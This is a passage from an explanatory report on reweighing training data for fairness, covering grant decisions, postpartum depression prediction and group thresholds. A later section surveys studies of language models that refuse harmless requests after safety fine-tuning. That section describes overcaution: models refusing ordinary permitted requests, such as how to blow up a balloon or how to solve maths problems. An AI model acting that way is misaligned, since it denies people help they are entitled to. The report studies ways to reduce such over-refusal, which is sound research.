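| 80% | 10%, 7% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, where the minority had the higher base rate, the model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases before reweighing and 36.8% after. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, and 74% of that narrowing came from the rise in the minority's miss rate. When the higher-rate group was the majority, the rise in its miss rate accounted for only 15% of the narrowing. The group with the lower base rate benefited, and its miss rate fell by 11.2 points when it was the minority. When the base rates were equal, reweighing changed almost nothing.

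Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the change in who was flagged. In the first row, the model flagged 154 fewer people per 10,000 members of the minority, 82 of them real cases and 72 false alarms. The missed cases and avoided false alarms nearly cancel in the accuracy figure because the people affected had probabilities near 50%, where either decision is about as likely to be right.

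Reweighing also removed only about half of the gap in how often the model flagged each group. Among people with the same other features, belonging to Group A raised the log-odds by 0.7, but the weights cancel only the 0.34 difference in log-odds between the groups' overall rates of 13.5% and 10%.

Reweighing raised the share of cases missed in a minority with the higher base rate by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points across the six classifiers. The decision tree missed nearly equal shares in both groups before reweighing, but afterwards the share it missed was 4.3 percentage points higher in the minority than in the majority.

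The simulated groups differed only in a group marker that the models received as input. In real data, other features often carry information about the group, and the effect may be less predictable if the model cannot use the marker.

Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, trained models on the records of 19,430 women who had just given birth at a Los Angeles hospital, to predict who would screen positive for depression on a questionnaire. Women from racial and ethnic minorities screened positive more often than non-Hispanic White women. Before reweighing, the models flagged minority women at a rate 23.8 percentage points higher than White women and missed a share of their positive screens that was 18.4 points lower. After reweighing, the gap in flag rates was 2.2 points, and the models missed a slightly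 larger share of positive screens among minority women than among White women. Wong and colleagues warn that the weights may bring back a bias against minority patients.

### When the labels undercount a group

The case against reweighing depends on the recorded labels being right. If a group's true cases often go unrecorded, its recorded base rate is too low, and raising its predicted risk may correct an injustice.

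When researchers use diagnoses as labels, differences in recorded rates may not match differences in illness, and postpartum depression may be an example. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, tested a prediction model at an urban medical centre where, in 2019, the recorded rate among non-White patients was less than half that among White patients. They thought the records probably reflected who got treatment more than who was ill. In another postpartum depression model, described in the 2022 review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, reweighing raised the ratio between two racial groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.31 to 0.79 and almost closed a 19-point gap in recall. But that recall counts only recorded cases, so it cannot show whether the model found patients whom doctors had missed.

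Even when labels undercount a group, reweighing may be the wrong correction. The third grant office described earlier had wrongly rejected 200 deserving applicants. Suppose they were a random half of the 400 deserving applicants in Group B. The true base rate is then 50% in both groups, but the label counts match those in the first table of this section, so Kamiran and Calders' formula gives the same weights. The table below compares three ways to train this office's model.

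| Training | A: deserving accepted (of 100) | A: undeserving accepted (of 100) | B: deserving accepted (of 400) | B: undeserving accepted (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels, no weights | 69 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Reweighed by group and label | 36 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| Weight of 3 on Group B's acceptances only | 69 | 31 | 277 | 123 |

Without weights, the model accepts nobody from Group B. The office had rejected half of that group's deserving applicants, so even an outstanding application had at most a 50% chance of a recorded acceptance. Reweighing helps Group B a little and harms Group A, whose labels were correct, because it pulls both groups towards the recorded overall rate of 30%, which is too low. Increasing the weight of only Group B's acceptances until the group's weighted acceptance rate matches Group A's recorded rate gives the same decisions as training on the true labels.

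*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies this kind of one-sided weighting. It also proves that a model trained on biased labels can recover the best classifier if training forces it to have the same accept recall in both groups, a condition known as equal opportunity. The proof assumes that both groups have the same true base rate, that the labels are not too noisy and that the correctly labelled group is large enough. Forcing the same acceptance rate instead works in fewer situations. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proves a related result, that weighting the examples can make training on biased labels equivalent to training on true ones if the bias arose in the way the paper assumes.

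These methods do harm if the assumption about base rates is wrong. If Group B's recorded rate of 25% were correct, a weight of 3 would make the office accept 185 of the group's 600 undeserving applicants instead of 33.

### Evidence about the labels

Label counts cannot show whether a group's lower rate is real. To check, the office could ask experts to reassess 100 randomly chosen rejected applications from each group without telling them the applicant's group. If they found that about 33 of Group B's rejections deserved a grant and almost none of Group A's did, labeling errors would explain the difference in base rates. If they found few mistakes in either group, the difference would be real.

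The medical equivalent is to find out what share of ill people in each group have a recorded diagnosis. *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis* covers 79,992 deliveries in a Midwestern health system. Black, Hispanic and Asian women were more likely than non-Hispanic White women to be screened for depression, but their odds of a diagnosis were 0.16 to 0.60 times as high. Lower rates of illness could explain that gap, but a review, *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality*, reports a study of 655 women in which Black women had about twice the odds of depressive symptoms that White women had. Together, the results suggest that diagnoses undercount Black women's cases.

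Comparing symptoms and diagnoses in the same women is a more direct test. For births in Michigan from 2016 to 2020, *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders* links mothers' survey answers about their symptoms to their claims from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Questionnaires can undercount too. Wong and colleagues cite research in which low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Clinical interviews with a random sample from each group would be a better check, but they take much longer.

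The choice of label can reverse the effect of reweighing. The weights usually raise minority women's predicted risk when the labels are diagnoses, but lower it when the labels are questionnaire results. Replacing a bad label is therefore often better than weighting it. When researchers retrained an insurer's model to predict illness instead of the cost of care, the share of Black patients who could benefit from extra help rose significantly, according to *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review.

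### Separate thresholds for each group

Reweighing is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold if the model takes group as an input. The grant office would get the same decisions from the unweighted model if it accepted Group A applicants with at least a 70% chance of deserving a grant and Group B applicants with at least a 44% chance. Stating the policy as two thresholds makes it easier to question.

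Thresholds also let the office choose which groups' errors to change. Suppose it wants to reject the same share of deserving applicants in both groups. It has two simple ways to do it:

- Lowering Group B's threshold to 25% would accept 83 more deserving applicants and 152 more undeserving ones, so the office would make about 69 more mistakes.
- Raising Group A's threshold to 75% would reject 42 more deserving applicants and 25 more undeserving ones, so the office would make about 16 more mistakes.

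The second way reduces accuracy less because Group A is small, but it doesn't help anyone who deserves a grant. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates a known result that the most accurate classifier under such a fairness rule uses a threshold that depends on the group. An analyst who looks for the most accurate solution may therefore end up harming the smaller group.

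Levelling down means making a system fairer by making the better-off group worse off. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found this risk in a system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. The system met its targets for showing ads more evenly across groups, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not prohibit this reduction.

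### Choosing a target rate

The office could instead decide what share of each group to accept. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels*, train models to aim for a chosen rate, and prove that a group's accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. Even a perfect model would make these mistakes if the office wanted one rate for both groups:

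| Target acceptance rate | Minimum mistakes in Group A (of 200) | Minimum mistakes in Group B (of 800) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Group B's base rate) | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 37.5% (average of the two) | 25 | 100 | 87.5% |
| 50% (Group A's base rate) | 0 | 200 | 80% |

The most accurate target acceptance rate puts every unavoidable error on the smaller group. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the average of the two groups' base rates a fairer target because it limits accuracy equally in both groups.

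They tested their method on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. With logistic regression, the ratio between the two sexes' rates of positive predictions rose from 0.52 to 0.93, while accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%. But they had first removed people from the test data until high earners were equally common in both sexes. They argue that a model built to correct unequal labels should not be judged on labels with the same inequality. If the difference between the sexes is real, though, such a test misses much of the loss in accuracy.

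Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, instead try to match each group's acceptance rate to its current base rate. They train several classifiers per group on different class mixes, estimate the group's base rate among the new cases, and use the classifier whose acceptance rate is closest to it. Base rates can change quickly. In US records of defendants, the share who reoffended rose from 33% to 64% among White defendants between 2013 and 2014, and from 49% to 71% among Black defendants. The method needs enough data to train separate models for every group, and accepting the right number of people from a group does not make the individual decisions correct. The method also reproduces any bias in the labels, which in these records count a new arrest as reoffending.

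### Objections to using group membership

Separate thresholds treat two people with the same predicted chance differently because of their group. Kamiran and Calders reject this for their own method, warning that it can amount to reverse discrimination, for which an organisation may be legally accountable. They also find it contradictory to use a sensitive attribute in decisions that should not depend on it. Their version of reweighing uses the group only during training.

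Using a difference in base rates may also be illegal, even when the difference is real. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although men have more road accidents. Kamiran and Calders also discuss lenders who use ethnicity to guess whether an applicant's family could help with repayments. This might predict defaults more accurately, but it judges applicants by their group's average and is illegal.

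Leaving the group out of a model's inputs does not necessarily remove the gap in positive predictions, because other features may reveal the group. When Kamiran and Calders removed sex from a decision tree trained on census incomes, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions went from 16.5 to 16.7 percentage points. On Dutch census data, the same change cut the gap from 35 points to 18.

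In Liu and colleagues' study, hospital reviewers objected to using race as a predictor, partly because doctors would see it listed among the reasons for a patient's risk score and might not know how to act on it. The team compared five remedies and chose to remove race and retrain without weights. At a threshold of 30%, that model found 94% of the recorded cases in 2019, while the three reweighed versions found 66% to 72%. Reweighing by group and label does not change the overall class mix, so it is not obvious why those versions found so many fewer cases. The chosen model still flagged non-White patients about half as often as White patients, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could perpetuate the disparity if non-White patients are underdiagnosed.

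## Does adding harmless examples cure a language model that refuses too much?

Adding harmless examples only partly cures a language model that refuses too much. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a language model on refusals of harmful requests, and it then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data makes such a model refuse less, but the model usually answers more harmful requests too. Harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones work better because they teach the model to tell the two apart.

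### Refusals as a training prior

Developers make language models safer partly by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. If answering counts as accepting, the share of each kind of example works like a training prior. Refusing a harmless request, called over-refusal, is a false reject, and answering a harmful one is a false accept. By the odds-shift logic, a larger share of refusals should make the model more likely to refuse every request.

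In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models that can write Arabic, each on refusals alone and on several mixtures, and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last column assumes two bell curves of equal width, as in the grant example, and gives the distance between their centres that would produce the two refusal rates.

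| Fine-tuning data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8.3% | 1.9 |
| 95% harmless | 92.0% | 18.8% | 2.3 |
| 80% harmless | 95.8% | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| 70% harmless | 96.0% | 30.6% | 2.3 |
| Refusals only, 10 steps | 92.0% | 18.4% | 2.3 |
| Refusals only, 20 steps | 99.7% | 65.6% | 2.3 |
| Refusals only, 100 steps | 100.0% | 94.9% | – |

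After 100 training steps on refusals alone, with 32 examples per step, all five models refused about 94% or more of the harmless prompts. Two of them had reached nearly 100% by step 10.

Harmless examples prevented this collapse, but changing their share mainly moved the cut-off. The distance was about the same for every mixture. Ten training steps on refusals alone gave almost the same refusal rates as a full run on 95% harmless examples. In each of the other four models, the distances for the 80% and 95% mixtures differed by about 0.1 or less. Zbib and colleagues warn that the amount of training varied between runs, so their results do not isolate the effect of the mixture.

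The label counts poorly predicted how often a model would refuse. Only 5% of the examples in the 95% mixture were refusals, yet Qwen2.5-7B refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as before, while Fanar's refusal rate fell from 29% to 9%. A fine-tuned model already has tendencies from its earlier training, and the mix adjusts those tendencies.

For each model, Zbib and colleagues picked the run that refused the fewest harmless prompts while refusing at least 90% of the harmful ones. The chosen runs refused 14% to 23% of the harmless prompts. Four used 95% harmless examples, and Fanar's used 80%.

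Training a model only on refusals can make it refuse many harmless requests, even when the refusals target a narrow topic. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer ordinary questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the manipulative requests from 9% to 85%, but also raised it from 2% to 74% on the safe prompts in XSTest, which look harmful but are not.

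Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, carries the same risk. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts with harmful ones to keep the model from refusing everything. They note that training models to reason about safety before answering has only partly reduced over-refusal.

### The wording of the refusals

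Kim and Kim fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and between 256 and 2,048 harmful requests. In one version, the responses to the harmful requests contained only a refusal statement, such as an apology and "I can't help with that". In another, they contained only a rationale, which explained why the request was dangerous or illegal. The table shows the share of harmless look-alike requests that each model answered.

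| Model | Statement only, 256 examples | Statement only, 2,048 examples | Rationale only, 256 examples | Rationale only, 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 18% | 65% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 19% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 39% | 68% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 43% | 76% | 66% |

Adding refusal statements made all four models answer fewer harmless requests. With rationales, Llama held steady, but the other three still lost 9 to 15 points. Models trained on rationales always answered more look-alikes than models trained on the same number of refusal statements.

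Safety declined only slightly. After training on 2,048 examples, no model in the table answered more than 4% of the requests in either of two harmful test sets. Results varied more with fewer examples, and Mistral answered 12% of one set after training on 512 rationales.

Kim and Kim think that a stock phrase teaches a model to react to surface features of a request. In one experiment, they added the refusal statement only to responses to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama went from answering 88% of harmless requests containing it, such as questions about photography, to answering 72%. When they added the statement to responses to requests containing other words, Llama still answered 88% to 90%. Even a friendly fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", cut the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that Llama answered from 65% to 45%.

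### 248 matched examples against 22,000 generic ones

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of the harmless examples matters more than their number. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes asking for help and mentioning making a video. If the training data always pair these parts with a refusal, the model may start refusing any request that contains them. Xue and colleagues call such parts refusal triggers.

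The researchers used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful intent from harmful training requests, which gave 248 matched harmless examples. For comparison, they used about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They fine-tuned two models that had previously answered most harmful requests. The table averages the results over five harmless and three harmful test sets.

| Model | Harmless training examples | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
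|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3 | 22,000 generic | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 248 matched | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Before training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22,000 generic | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 248 matched | 28.5% | 3.2% |

The matched examples cut false rejects by 39 to 61 points and raised false accepts by 3 to 4 points. The generic set was almost 90 times as large but did not produce fewer refusals, so the number of harmless examples is not the only thing that matters.

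The matched examples worked better when they closely resembled the harmful requests. When the researchers reworded them to be less similar, the refusal rate on one harmless test rose from 21% to 55%, and a looser rewording raised it to 60%. With the generic examples, the rate was 57%.

A generic harmless request, such as one for a recipe, differs from a harmful request in almost every way, so a model can fit both while refusing anything that vaguely resembles a harmful request. If a harmless example is matched to a harmful one so that they differ only in intent, the model has to learn to recognise intent to fit both.

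This explanation does not cover all the results. After training with the generic examples, Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of primary-school maths problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. The version trained with the matched examples refused 1%. One possible reason is that the generic examples had little influence on training in that run, because the method weights refusals and answers separately in the loss, much like class weights. In another experiment, reducing the weight on refusals from 1 to 0.2 lowered the refusal rate on the matched requests from 100% to 71%, still far above the 4% before training.

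With matched examples, both models still refused more harmless requests than before safety training, including over half of those in a particularly difficult test. With reinforcement learning, matched examples cut Llama 3's average refusals of harmless requests from 35% to 16%, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 3% to 13%.

In a second test, López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote harmful requests about politics as pairs on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless versions to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests in 1,539 new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the distance between the centres grew from 1.8 to 2.9, whereas changing the mix in the Arabic study left it almost unchanged.

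The answers paired with harmless requests also affect how often a model refuses. The same team replaced another model's answers with ones that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and an automatic checker approved. Although the requests were nearly identical, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Harmful answers became modestly more common.

### How refusals spread during training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how learning to refuse one request affects the response to another. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. In simplified form, their account is:

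change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is the harmful request in the training data, x′ is any other request, and K measures how strongly a training step on x changes the model's output for x′. If the model processes x and x′ similarly, K is large, and training the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, K between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes was high and stayed about the same throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore never separated the two groups, and refusals of both rose together. In the early and middle stages of training, the model had about a 10% chance of refusing even an unrelated request to describe how a hurricane forms.

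Their remedy adds a stage before safety training, using a contrastive loss to push the model's internal representations of harmful requests away from those of harmless look-alikes. They used 500 harmful requests and 250 look-alikes from XSTest, then carried out safety training as usual.

On four other tests of harmless look-alikes, the average share answered rose from 72–82%, depending on the model, to 88–92%. The share of safe responses to harmful requests rose by nine points in the smallest model and changed by at most two in the two larger ones. Adding XSTest look-alikes to the safety training data raised the average share answered for only one of the three models, from 72% to 78%. Those look-alikes were not matched to the harmful requests in the training data, which may be why they helped less than Xue and colleagues' examples.

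The extra stage made some answers worse. A language-model judge preferred the two larger models' answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained versions only 46% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Llama 3's score on a test of science questions also fell from 56% to 51%.

### Where the parallel breaks

A grant classifier gives one of two labels, but a language model writes text that may refuse, answer or do some of both. Zbib and colleagues had people check 300 responses. Of the responses to harmful prompts, 44 did not effectively refuse. Among these, 25 gave harmful help, 9 mixed a refusal with some help, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe. Counting all 44 as false accepts would overstate the harm.

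The rules for counting refusals can also differ between harmful and harmless requests. In Kim and Kim's study, a response that gives a warning and then the requested information counts as an answer if the request is harmful but as a refusal if it is harmless, so it is an error in both cases.

Automatic refusal detectors also make mistakes. On a balanced part of the human check, the detector that Zbib and colleagues used counted refusals for 82.0% of harmful prompts and 16.7% of harmless ones, while humans counted 76.7% and 23.3%. The detector therefore overstated how well the models distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Xue and colleagues instead searched for typical refusal phrases, which could miss a refusal that gives only a rationale.

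A language model has no single probability threshold that a developer can adjust after training, but a separate classifier that screens requests does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber abilities. It expected them to keep blocking some harmless uses.

The largest gap is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful in actual use. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. About 29% of its refusals are mistakes if 1 request in 20 is harmful, and about 95% are if 1 in 1,000 is. Test sets don't show how common harmful requests are in use, because their designers choose the proportions. Harmful prompts make up about 10% of the main Arabic test set and 29% of a smaller one that Zbib and colleagues also used.

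Companies publish little about what share of real requests are harmful. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, says that the vast majority of requests are not malicious, and suggests that Fable 5's safeguards step in on roughly 5% of ordinary queries. Together, these claims would imply many false alarms, but the commentary gives no measured share of harmful requests, which a developer needs to use the correction formula for a changed class mix.
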